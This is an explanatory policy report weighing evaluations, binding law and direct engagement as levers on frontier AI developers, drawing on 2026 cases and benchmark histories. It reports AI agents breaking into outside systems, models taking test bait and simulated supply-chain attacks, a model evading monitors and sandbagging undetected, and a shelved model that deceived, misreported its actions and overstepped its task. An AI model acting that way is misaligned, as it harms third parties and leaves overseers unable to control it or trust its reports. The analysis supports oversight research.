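# Evaluations, law and direct engagement: what changes how AI developers build and release their systems

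## What it means to change an AI system, and how to measure a lever's effect

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and decide how to release them. Researchers, legislators, customers, investors and the companies' own staff often want those models built or released differently. They can test the models and publish the results, pass and enforce laws, or deal directly with the companies. Policy writers call each of these means of influence a lever, and they disagree about which deserves the most effort.

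A developer is a company that trains an AI model and decides whether and how to release it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. A lever works only if it changes one of a developer's decisions, so comparing the levers requires some idea of what those decisions are.

### Who decides what, and when

Developers first choose the text and practice tasks from which a model learns, and some also write down the behaviour they want. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, writes and revises a document called the Model Spec for this purpose. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the November 2026 version with the previous one. Among other changes, OpenAI moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the top of the document's hierarchy to a level at which users can override it. Few people outside the company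 would notice such an edit, but it can affect how the model acts for everyone who uses it.

Safeguards come next: trained refusals, filters, monitoring of users and limits on who gets access. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is unusually clear about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints, reviews the test results and can recommend release, more testing, stronger safeguards or different terms of release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides whether to release the system and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

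Developers use models internally between training and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that far less is known about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on release, and that some researchers suspect developers may largely lack internal rules for it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal use matters because what a developer does with a model internally shapes the models it later sells.

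The release decision gets the most public attention, but it comes late. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. They argue that earlier decisions, such as which training environments staff filtered, which evaluations they ran and which incidents they classed as minor, can make the release inevitable. Someone who objects on launch day is therefore contesting all of those earlier decisions too.

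After releasing a model, developers continue to retrain it, tighten or loosen its filters, and cut off users. If they have published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), later fixes do not reach copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) commits the company to considering every six months whether the risk report on its most capable models needs updating.

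OpenAI describes who makes decisions more fully than some companies do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% for its description of its own governance, because the company outlined a process of planning, evaluating and deciding but gave too little detail about which bodies make the decisions. Formal rights for outsiders are even rarer. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave two rights to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from management. The trust can request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, but neither right lets it stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

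### The three levers

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can push it into doing. It works as a lever mainly through its result, which gives the developer a fault to fix and everyone else a reason to ask about that fault. Consumer groups do something similar when they crash-test new cars and publish star ratings.

Law means binding rules with a penalty for breaking them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 passed, but many of these concern matters such as election deepfakes and do not affect how developers train models. It describes three main tools for regulating developers: disclosure, testing and oversight requirements, and liability for harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect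 on 1 January 2026, mostly uses disclosure. It also lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own framework, though how much this deters developers depends on how likely they are to be penalized.

Direct engagement means dealing with a developer without legal compulsion. Examples include a taxi firm telling a carmaker that it will buy only cars with automatic braking, and an engineer arguing with her manager.

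Real cases often combine the levers. In autumn 2026 Anthropic invited Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, to review internal data and interview staff. This evaluation took place because the developer agreed to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed that the law require evaluators with similar access.

### Five yardsticks

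The most important measure of a lever is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what a developer did and what it would have done without the lever. A law that requires something every developer already does has almost no counterfactual effect at first, but it may have one later if a developer wants to stop.

Depth is how far into the system a change goes. The shallowest changes are to documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The document gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary an oversight role for EU purposes, but refers readers to the older framework for detail on who decides about releases. Changes to safeguards go deeper. OpenAI says it cut its research clusters off from the internet after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Changes to the model itself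 go deepest, such as filtering the training data so that the model never acquires a specific piece of dangerous knowledge. A deeper change is not always more valuable, since a good filter on a model's inputs or outputs can prevent more harm than a clumsy round of retraining. But anyone who obtains the model's weights can run it without those filters, and adding knowledge the model never learned is harder.

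Coverage is the share of developers that a lever reaches. Voluntary measures can spread. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. But voluntary measures may not reach the companies that worry people most. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as quoted in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), thinks only law can ensure widespread compliance.

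Durability is how long the change lasts, and speed is how soon it begins. Speed matters more in AI than in most industries because the product changes quickly. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A rule that takes effect after two and a half years will apply to models quite different from the ones that prompted it.

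### Why announcements are weak evidence

Counting developers' announcements can overstate how much they have changed, because what a company delivers can be narrower than what it promised. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company with the access of an employee. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of partners and the planned investigations but judged that the programme did not meet the pledge. An NPR report, reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read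 the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Other announcements are hard to check. In late 2026 OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, as a contribution to a shared way to track progress. The figures come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply a similar standard to governance, calling a power to stop a model "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested that power.

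Even a specific, dated announcement may leave the baseline unknown. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said Anthropic would delay pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and Amodei said this research would recover some of the lost time. Only Anthropic knows what its schedule would otherwise have been.

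### Who gets the credit

Even if the delay was real and set Anthropic back six weeks, it is unclear which lever produced it. METR had just published its estimate of Anthropic's accelerating progress. Anthropic had found earlier in the year that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Amodei was asking for federal legislation that would also bind his rivals, and the company had listed its shares eleven days before. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence of why a company acted, but the rise makes it harder to assume that restraint only hurt the company.

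OpenAI's changes in August 2026 present the same difficulty. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* soon after the Hugging Face break-in, while it was assessing a new model with worrying hacking abilities. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said the new measures were not solely a response to the break-in. That may well be true, but we still don't know how much each cause contributed.

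More candour from companies would make a lever's effect easier to measure, but part of the difficulty is logical. In an invented example, a developer has a 0.2 probability of fixing a fault without outside pressure. The probability rises to 0.8 if a published test exposes the fault, if a law threatens a fine, or if both happen. With both in place, removing either one alone leaves the probability at 0.8. Each lever therefore has a counterfactual effect of zero, although together they raised the probability by 0.6.

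Now suppose that the probability stays at 0.2 under either pressure alone and rises to 0.8 only under both. Removing either one would lower it by 0.6, so advocates of testing and advocates of law can each claim the whole effect. Their claims add up to 1.2, twice the actual increase.

A single case cannot show which of these situations held. It is more informative to compare developers subject to a law with developers outside it, or the same developer before and after a test. Internal records would help too, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. The levers also influence one another over time. GovAI notes that the voluntary frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so part of the credit for what those laws achieve belongs to the companies and campaigners who had made such frameworks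 normal.

### A simple formula

Three quantities are enough for a rough comparison:

effect = share of developers covered × rise in the probability of the desired behaviour × months it lasts

The result is the expected number of extra months of the desired behaviour from an average developer. The first term is coverage and the second is counterfactual effect. The third depends on both durability and speed, because a lever that starts late has fewer months to work.

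The numbers in this example are invented. Over 60 months, an organisation repeatedly tests 30% of developers and publishes the results, which raises the probability of the desired behaviour among those developers from 0.5 to 0.9. A law would cover 90% of developers but raise the probability only from 0.5 to 0.7, and it would start after 30 months.

| Invented case | Share covered | Rise in probability | Months | Effect |
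|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, renewed throughout | 0.3 | 0.4 | 60 | 7.2 |
| Law, from month 30 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 30 | 5.4 |
| Testing that stops after two years | 0.3 | 0.4 | 24 | 2.9 |

Testing has the larger effect if its funding continues. If funding ends after two years and developers return to their old habits, the law has a much larger effect. The two are equal if testing lasts 45 months. If effects are measured over more than 90 months, the law has a larger effect than even testing that never stops, because its late start matters less over a longer period. People who disagree about the two levers may therefore agree about how each works and differ only on how long funding will last or how far ahead to look.

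The formula leaves out a good deal, above all the severity of the harm. It counts a month in which a chatbot avoids giving bad tax advice the same as a month in which it refuses to help with a biological weapon. The formula also treats all developers alike, though which ones a lever misses may matter most. If the tested 30% of developers serve 80% of users, weighting by users raises the effect of continuous testing from 7.2 to 19.2. If the 10% that escape the law include the only developer whose model can do serious damage, the law does almost nothing about that danger, even though its calculated effect is 5.4. Missing one developer can also lead others to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully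 rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

The formula also doesn't measure how deep a change goes, unless its user defines the "desired behaviour" strictly. If publishing a document counts, almost any disclosure law will score well. Testing may also score higher than it should if passing a test counts, since Curl and Rozenshtein warn that developers might tune models to pass required tests without making them safer. And because the formula assesses one lever at a time, it misses cases where two levers together achieve what neither could alone.

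Four positions follow from different guesses about these quantities. Advocates of evaluations hold that developers fix what a credible test exposes, and that nobody can regulate or negotiate over an unmeasured fault. Advocates of law answer that only a binding rule makes reluctant developers act and keeps them acting when it becomes expensive. Those who favour direct engagement point out that companies make the decisive choices internally, mostly before outsiders could test or regulate the result. The fourth position is that each lever fails without the others, because testers need someone who can compel developers to respond, lawmakers need evidence of what to require, and those trying to persuade developers need the backing of both tests and law.

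## The case for evaluations

The case for evaluations begins with the value of measurement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a scorecard of what AI companies disclose, states that measurement "quantifies the status quo and orients progress". A test result could influence a developer in several ways. Engineers may adopt the test as a target, or a public ranking may embarrass the companies near the bottom. Testers may find a fault that the developer then fixes, or the result may trigger a rule that the developer wrote beforehand. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

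### The benchmark as a target

The history of SWE-bench shows how a benchmark (a fixed, shared set of test tasks) can attract effort and later lose its usefulness. *SWE-bench* (2023) opened by stating that language models "have outpaced our ability to evaluate them effectively". It collected 2,294 bug reports and requests that programmers had already resolved in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets the report or request, along with the code as it was before the fix, and has to write the change. Hidden tests then check whether the change works and whether it broke anything else. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

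Some of those problems were impossible as written, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and in August 2024 published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) tied the work to the company's Preparedness Framework, which at the time treated a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own as a key component of "Medium" risk from autonomous models. A high score could therefore both help sell a model and signal that it was risky. Developers began routinely reporting their scores when they released frontier models, and by February 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

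It is hard to say how much of that rise SWE-bench caused, because programmers pay for models that code well and developers would have worked on coding anyway. The most direct evidence that such tests influence research comes from a later audit, in which OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can end up "affecting research priorities". The warning suggests that developers use benchmark results to decide what to work on, as well as to measure finished research.

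OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is bad tests. Engineers examined 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Often the tests required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case they required a function with a particular name, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

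Those 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could earn honestly.

The other reason is contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers during training. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for some tasks each of the three reproduced the human-written fix or specific wording from the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning used the project's release notes to supply a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem did not ask for.

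The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 80.9%. If the higher figure is right, it is not reassuring, because a model could reach it only by passing many tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

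It is less clear whether safety benchmarks steer work in the same way, because developers have weaker reasons to try to score well on them. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published evaluations of what their flagship models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. In their view, the gap exists because a good capability score helps sell the model, while a published risk can help someone sue over it.

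Even so, OpenAI appears to have used a safety test as a target in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, the company took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted bait nearby to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its job. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests without its production safeguards. The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, never did, and OpenAI says it had paid special attention to keeping Astra within its authorised scope. That result is what we would expect if the test had steered Astra's development. But OpenAI designed the test, trained the model and scored the result, and the rate could also have fallen to zero if the company had fixed the model's behaviour on this test and little else.

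### Naming companies in public

Better evidence comes from an older technology, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial products of this kind. They broke the results down by skin tone and gender together, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for one group. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that the products were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong more than 30% of the time on darker-skinned women. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) gives the error rates for these two groups in one product, Face++, as 0.8% and 34.5%.

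The audit named IBM, Microsoft and Face++. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test to find out whether naming them had made a difference, and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. All three named companies had released updates within seven months, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4, most likely in percentage points. Amazon misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.50%. Their overall error rates, 8.66% and 6.60%, were also well above those of the three named companies.

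This is unusually close to a controlled experiment, since it applies the same test to companies that the first audit had publicly named and companies that it hadn't. But the first audit did not select companies at random, and the ones it named may have been more ready to improve. Raji and Buolamwini also had no earlier measurement of Amazon or Kairos, so those two may have been improving as well, from a worse start.

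Amazon's later results help with the second gap. After the follow-up named Amazon too, *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested its product on the same photographs and found an accuracy of at least 96.7% in every group. The error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from about 31% to 3.3% or less. The companies named first improved first, and Amazon improved after it was named. That order fits the advocates' account, although software of this kind was getting better generally.

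The same 2021 paper found that Amazon's accuracy for the worst-served group fell to 92.9% on a second collection of photographs, still far better than before the audit. *Saving Face* (2020) looked at other tasks, such as guessing age and detecting smiles. Microsoft and Amazon did best on gender, the task for which auditors had named them, while Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, did best at detecting faces. This pattern suggests that companies mainly fixed what the auditors had measured, but it is not strong evidence, because guessing someone's age is harder than choosing between two genders.

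The Foundation Model Transparency Index publicly compares companies that build general-purpose models. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses how much data it trained on. Two researchers score every indicator separately, and the company can contest the result before publication. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states that the index is meant to encourage developers to share more, as well as to record what they already share.

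| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in scores in 2024 is the best evidence that the index changes what companies do. That year the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise therefore reflects information that had not been public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) claims only that the index drives improvement "in tandem with other interventions", which is a sensible limit given its data.

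Then the average fell by 17 points, partly because the test got harder. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and left nine alone, deliberately making several stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The 2025 edition also added companies that disclose very little, such as xAI, which scored 14. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) likewise advised care in reading the drop, and in October 2026 it still described the index as being in its third edition.

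The new rules don't explain the whole drop, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic lost only five under the same rules. Seven companies agreed to submit reports, half as many as the year before, and Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined. The researchers still scored six companies that submitted no report, using public information. They sent all 13 companies their draft scores, and the exchanges that followed raised the average by almost 10 points. But the companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher.

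In the 2025 edition, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a humiliating rank but gain little from a high one. If so, the pressure of public comparison can lift the worst performers towards the average but is unlikely to move anyone beyond it. IBM's score of 95 shows that far more disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

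Wan and colleagues claim a specific effect in one area, the protection of model weights from theft. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their weights, and found that 11 had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because they were asked to for the index. The two groups of companies are not the same, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure how much disclosure changed. Nor does disclosing protections make them stronger.

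### Finding a fault and checking the repair

Testers can also report specific defects to the developer. Governments have set up bodies that do this for AI, notably the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When OpenAI first suspected that Astra had dangerous hacking skills, it promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra.

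AISI's work on Astra shows why outside inspectors are useful. Based on its own tests, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to what people had asked for and allowed. AISI found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. The attacks were simulated and touched no real systems, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two results are compatible, because a model can avoid one kind of unauthorised action and still take another, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's bait test would have concluded that the problem was solved.

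For this mechanism to work, the developer has to change something in response to the finding, and then somebody, preferably not the developer, has to repeat the test. All of these steps are on record for the facial-analysis audits, in which outsiders found the fault, the companies released new versions, and other outsiders tested those versions on the same photographs.

For frontier models, the last step often stays inside the company. OpenAI says that internal and external testers look for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and that it fixes what they find and retests each new model against earlier jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is probably a real improvement, but only OpenAI has vouched for it. AISI's finding could be checked more convincingly,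 because the institute could run the same simulation on OpenAI's next model and publish both numbers.

### When a result triggers a rule

The last mechanism requires only a rule the developer has already written and a test result that triggers it, so it can work without embarrassing the developer or involving an outside tester.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains such a rule for hacking. A model that reaches the level of ability called "Critical" requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help. It also reaches this level if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

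On 7 August 2026, a day after reviewing new test results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks models to build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor and discovered two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then watched it break out of a hardened web browser and take full control of an operating system.

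OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, but withheld its strongest hacking abilities. It gave those first to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders later. The company warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In November, it also restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

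Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns. The evaluation didn't cause all of the delay. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late partly "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", which would have happened whatever the evaluation found, and partly because OpenAI then took extra time over safety. The evaluation more plausibly led to the extra time and the limits on access. The limits matter more because they continued after the delay ended.

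At the end of September OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, one of the model's improvements contributed to the difficulty, because OpenAI had made it less inclined to give up on hard tasks and had to weigh that persistence against the risk that it would press on without permission.

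This is about as strong a case as advocates of evaluations could have. The developer had a finished product, a launch month and a conference for software developers the next day, and a test result outweighed all three. It is a less clear example of a rule written in advance, because "the bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra appears to have been a judgement about how much deception and overreach was too much. OpenAI had published the definition of "Critical", by contrast, before Astra met it.

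### Who chose the test and the threshold?

Sceptics point out that in both cases OpenAI chose the tests, set the thresholds and decided what followed. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the shelved model did worse than the previous one on two safety evaluations, and that the original report did not name those evaluations.

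Astra itself had also got worse in one respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the company could monitor it less well than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble, and when OpenAI pushed it to evade them, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI considered this serious enough to publish but still released the model. There may be a good reason why this decline did not stop a release when the other one did, but there is no published threshold that outsiders could use to check.

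Companies can also rewrite their own thresholds when these start to constrain them, so the thresholds give much less protection than their wording suggests. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments, and they gave no company more than a C+.

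OpenAI's answer is that it committed itself early. It first published the framework in December 2023, well before its models came near these levels, and when it paused work in August 2026 it said, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), "we always said we would take action". This answer has some merit. A company that wanted a threshold only for show would set it where no model would ever reach it, but OpenAI declared that its own flagship had crossed the threshold and accepted a delay. People generally give more weight to an admission that hurts the speaker, though this one also had a benefit for OpenAI, since a Critical rating tells customers how capable the model is.

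The stronger reply is that outsiders can choose the tests too. Buolamwini and Gebru chose their own, and so did AISI when it found what OpenAI's bait test had missed. Once a company publishes its own threshold, outsiders can also test a model against it and, if the model crosses it, ask why the company didn't act.

That answers the complaint about tests better than the complaint about thresholds. Outsiders can decide what to measure and publish damning results, but they cannot require a developer to halt a release because of them, and one company's threshold does not bind its rivals. Axios reports that days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

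## The case for binding law

Advocates of binding law want legislatures to settle some of a developer's decisions in advance, and want officials to be able to punish developers that disobey.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 308-word voluntary agreement to monitor their own progress. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in an Associated Press story carried by KSL. He pointed out that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, said in the same story that self-regulation had failed even to ensure that companies obey existing laws.

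### What compulsion adds

A voluntary measure covers only the companies that agree to it. Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but the duties in the EU AI Act still bind it. This limited coverage of voluntary measures matters most when one careless company could cause the harm that the others are trying to prevent. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei argues that a single noncompliant firm could endanger the public, so he wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines.

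Law can also protect careful companies from their competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals are each considering a month's delay to fix a fault. The delay costs each of them $20 million if both wait, but a company that waits alone loses $200 million as customers switch. Both might pay $20 million for a safer product but not $200 million. A law that makes both wait removes the extra $180 million loss.

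Companies that report incidents voluntarily can choose when to do so. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in spring 2026, and company officials knew for weeks without disclosing it, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. A legal duty to report sets a deadline and lets an official penalise a company that misses it, if the law's definition of an incident covers what happened.

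The last argument for binding law is its durability. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent voluntary measures as experiments, so the company could drop them without breaking a promise. A new chief executive could drop them within a day, whereas repealing a statute requires a vote of the legislature. Government action without a statute is also easy to reverse. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, and his administration cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

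Legislatures can weaken statutes as well. New York cut the penalties in its frontier AI law by 90% before the law took effect. But legislatures have to do this in public, and it takes them longer.

### Companies that ask for rules

Developers themselves now make much of the case for binding law. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws were not enough and that government should block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 9 September OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", meaning rules that depend on what a model can do. It asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting.

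OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them, which set up a framework for outside evaluation and audits of AI systems. NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* reports that the company had lobbied against some of the four. OpenAI said it changed its mind because of a recent jump in what models can do.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined the most detailed proposal, a federal law for frontier developers, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As Diario TI summarises it, a developer would have to assess a new model's risks when it starts training the model, when it starts using it internally and when it releases it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.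 After building a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. An expert agency would set capability thresholds that no developer could pass without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposes no figures.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. This is less definite than the company's September request, because developers could share standards without a law. VandeHei and Allen (2026) add in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, sees "no path forward without regulation".

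These statements are weak evidence that the companies want binding law, because a company risks little by asking for a law while Congress passes nothing. Critics quoted by the Associated Press suspected that the chief executives were trying to attract investors before listing their shares. Support for a specific bill is better evidence, and OpenAI endorsed Illinois SB 315, which will require it to undergo an audit every year.

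In September, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Companies don't need permission, and Anthropic later delayed its next model without any law requiring it. But Amodei called six weeks a substantial sacrifice when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, and nothing obliged those rivals to wait as well.

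### What the main laws require

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. Providers must document each model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

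Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The office can request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines.

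The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific steps. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign the code can't use it to show that they comply and have to do so some other way. A separate code covers the labelling of AI-generated content.

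California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. All three put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Mondaq notes that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

| Law | Main duties begin | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
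|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
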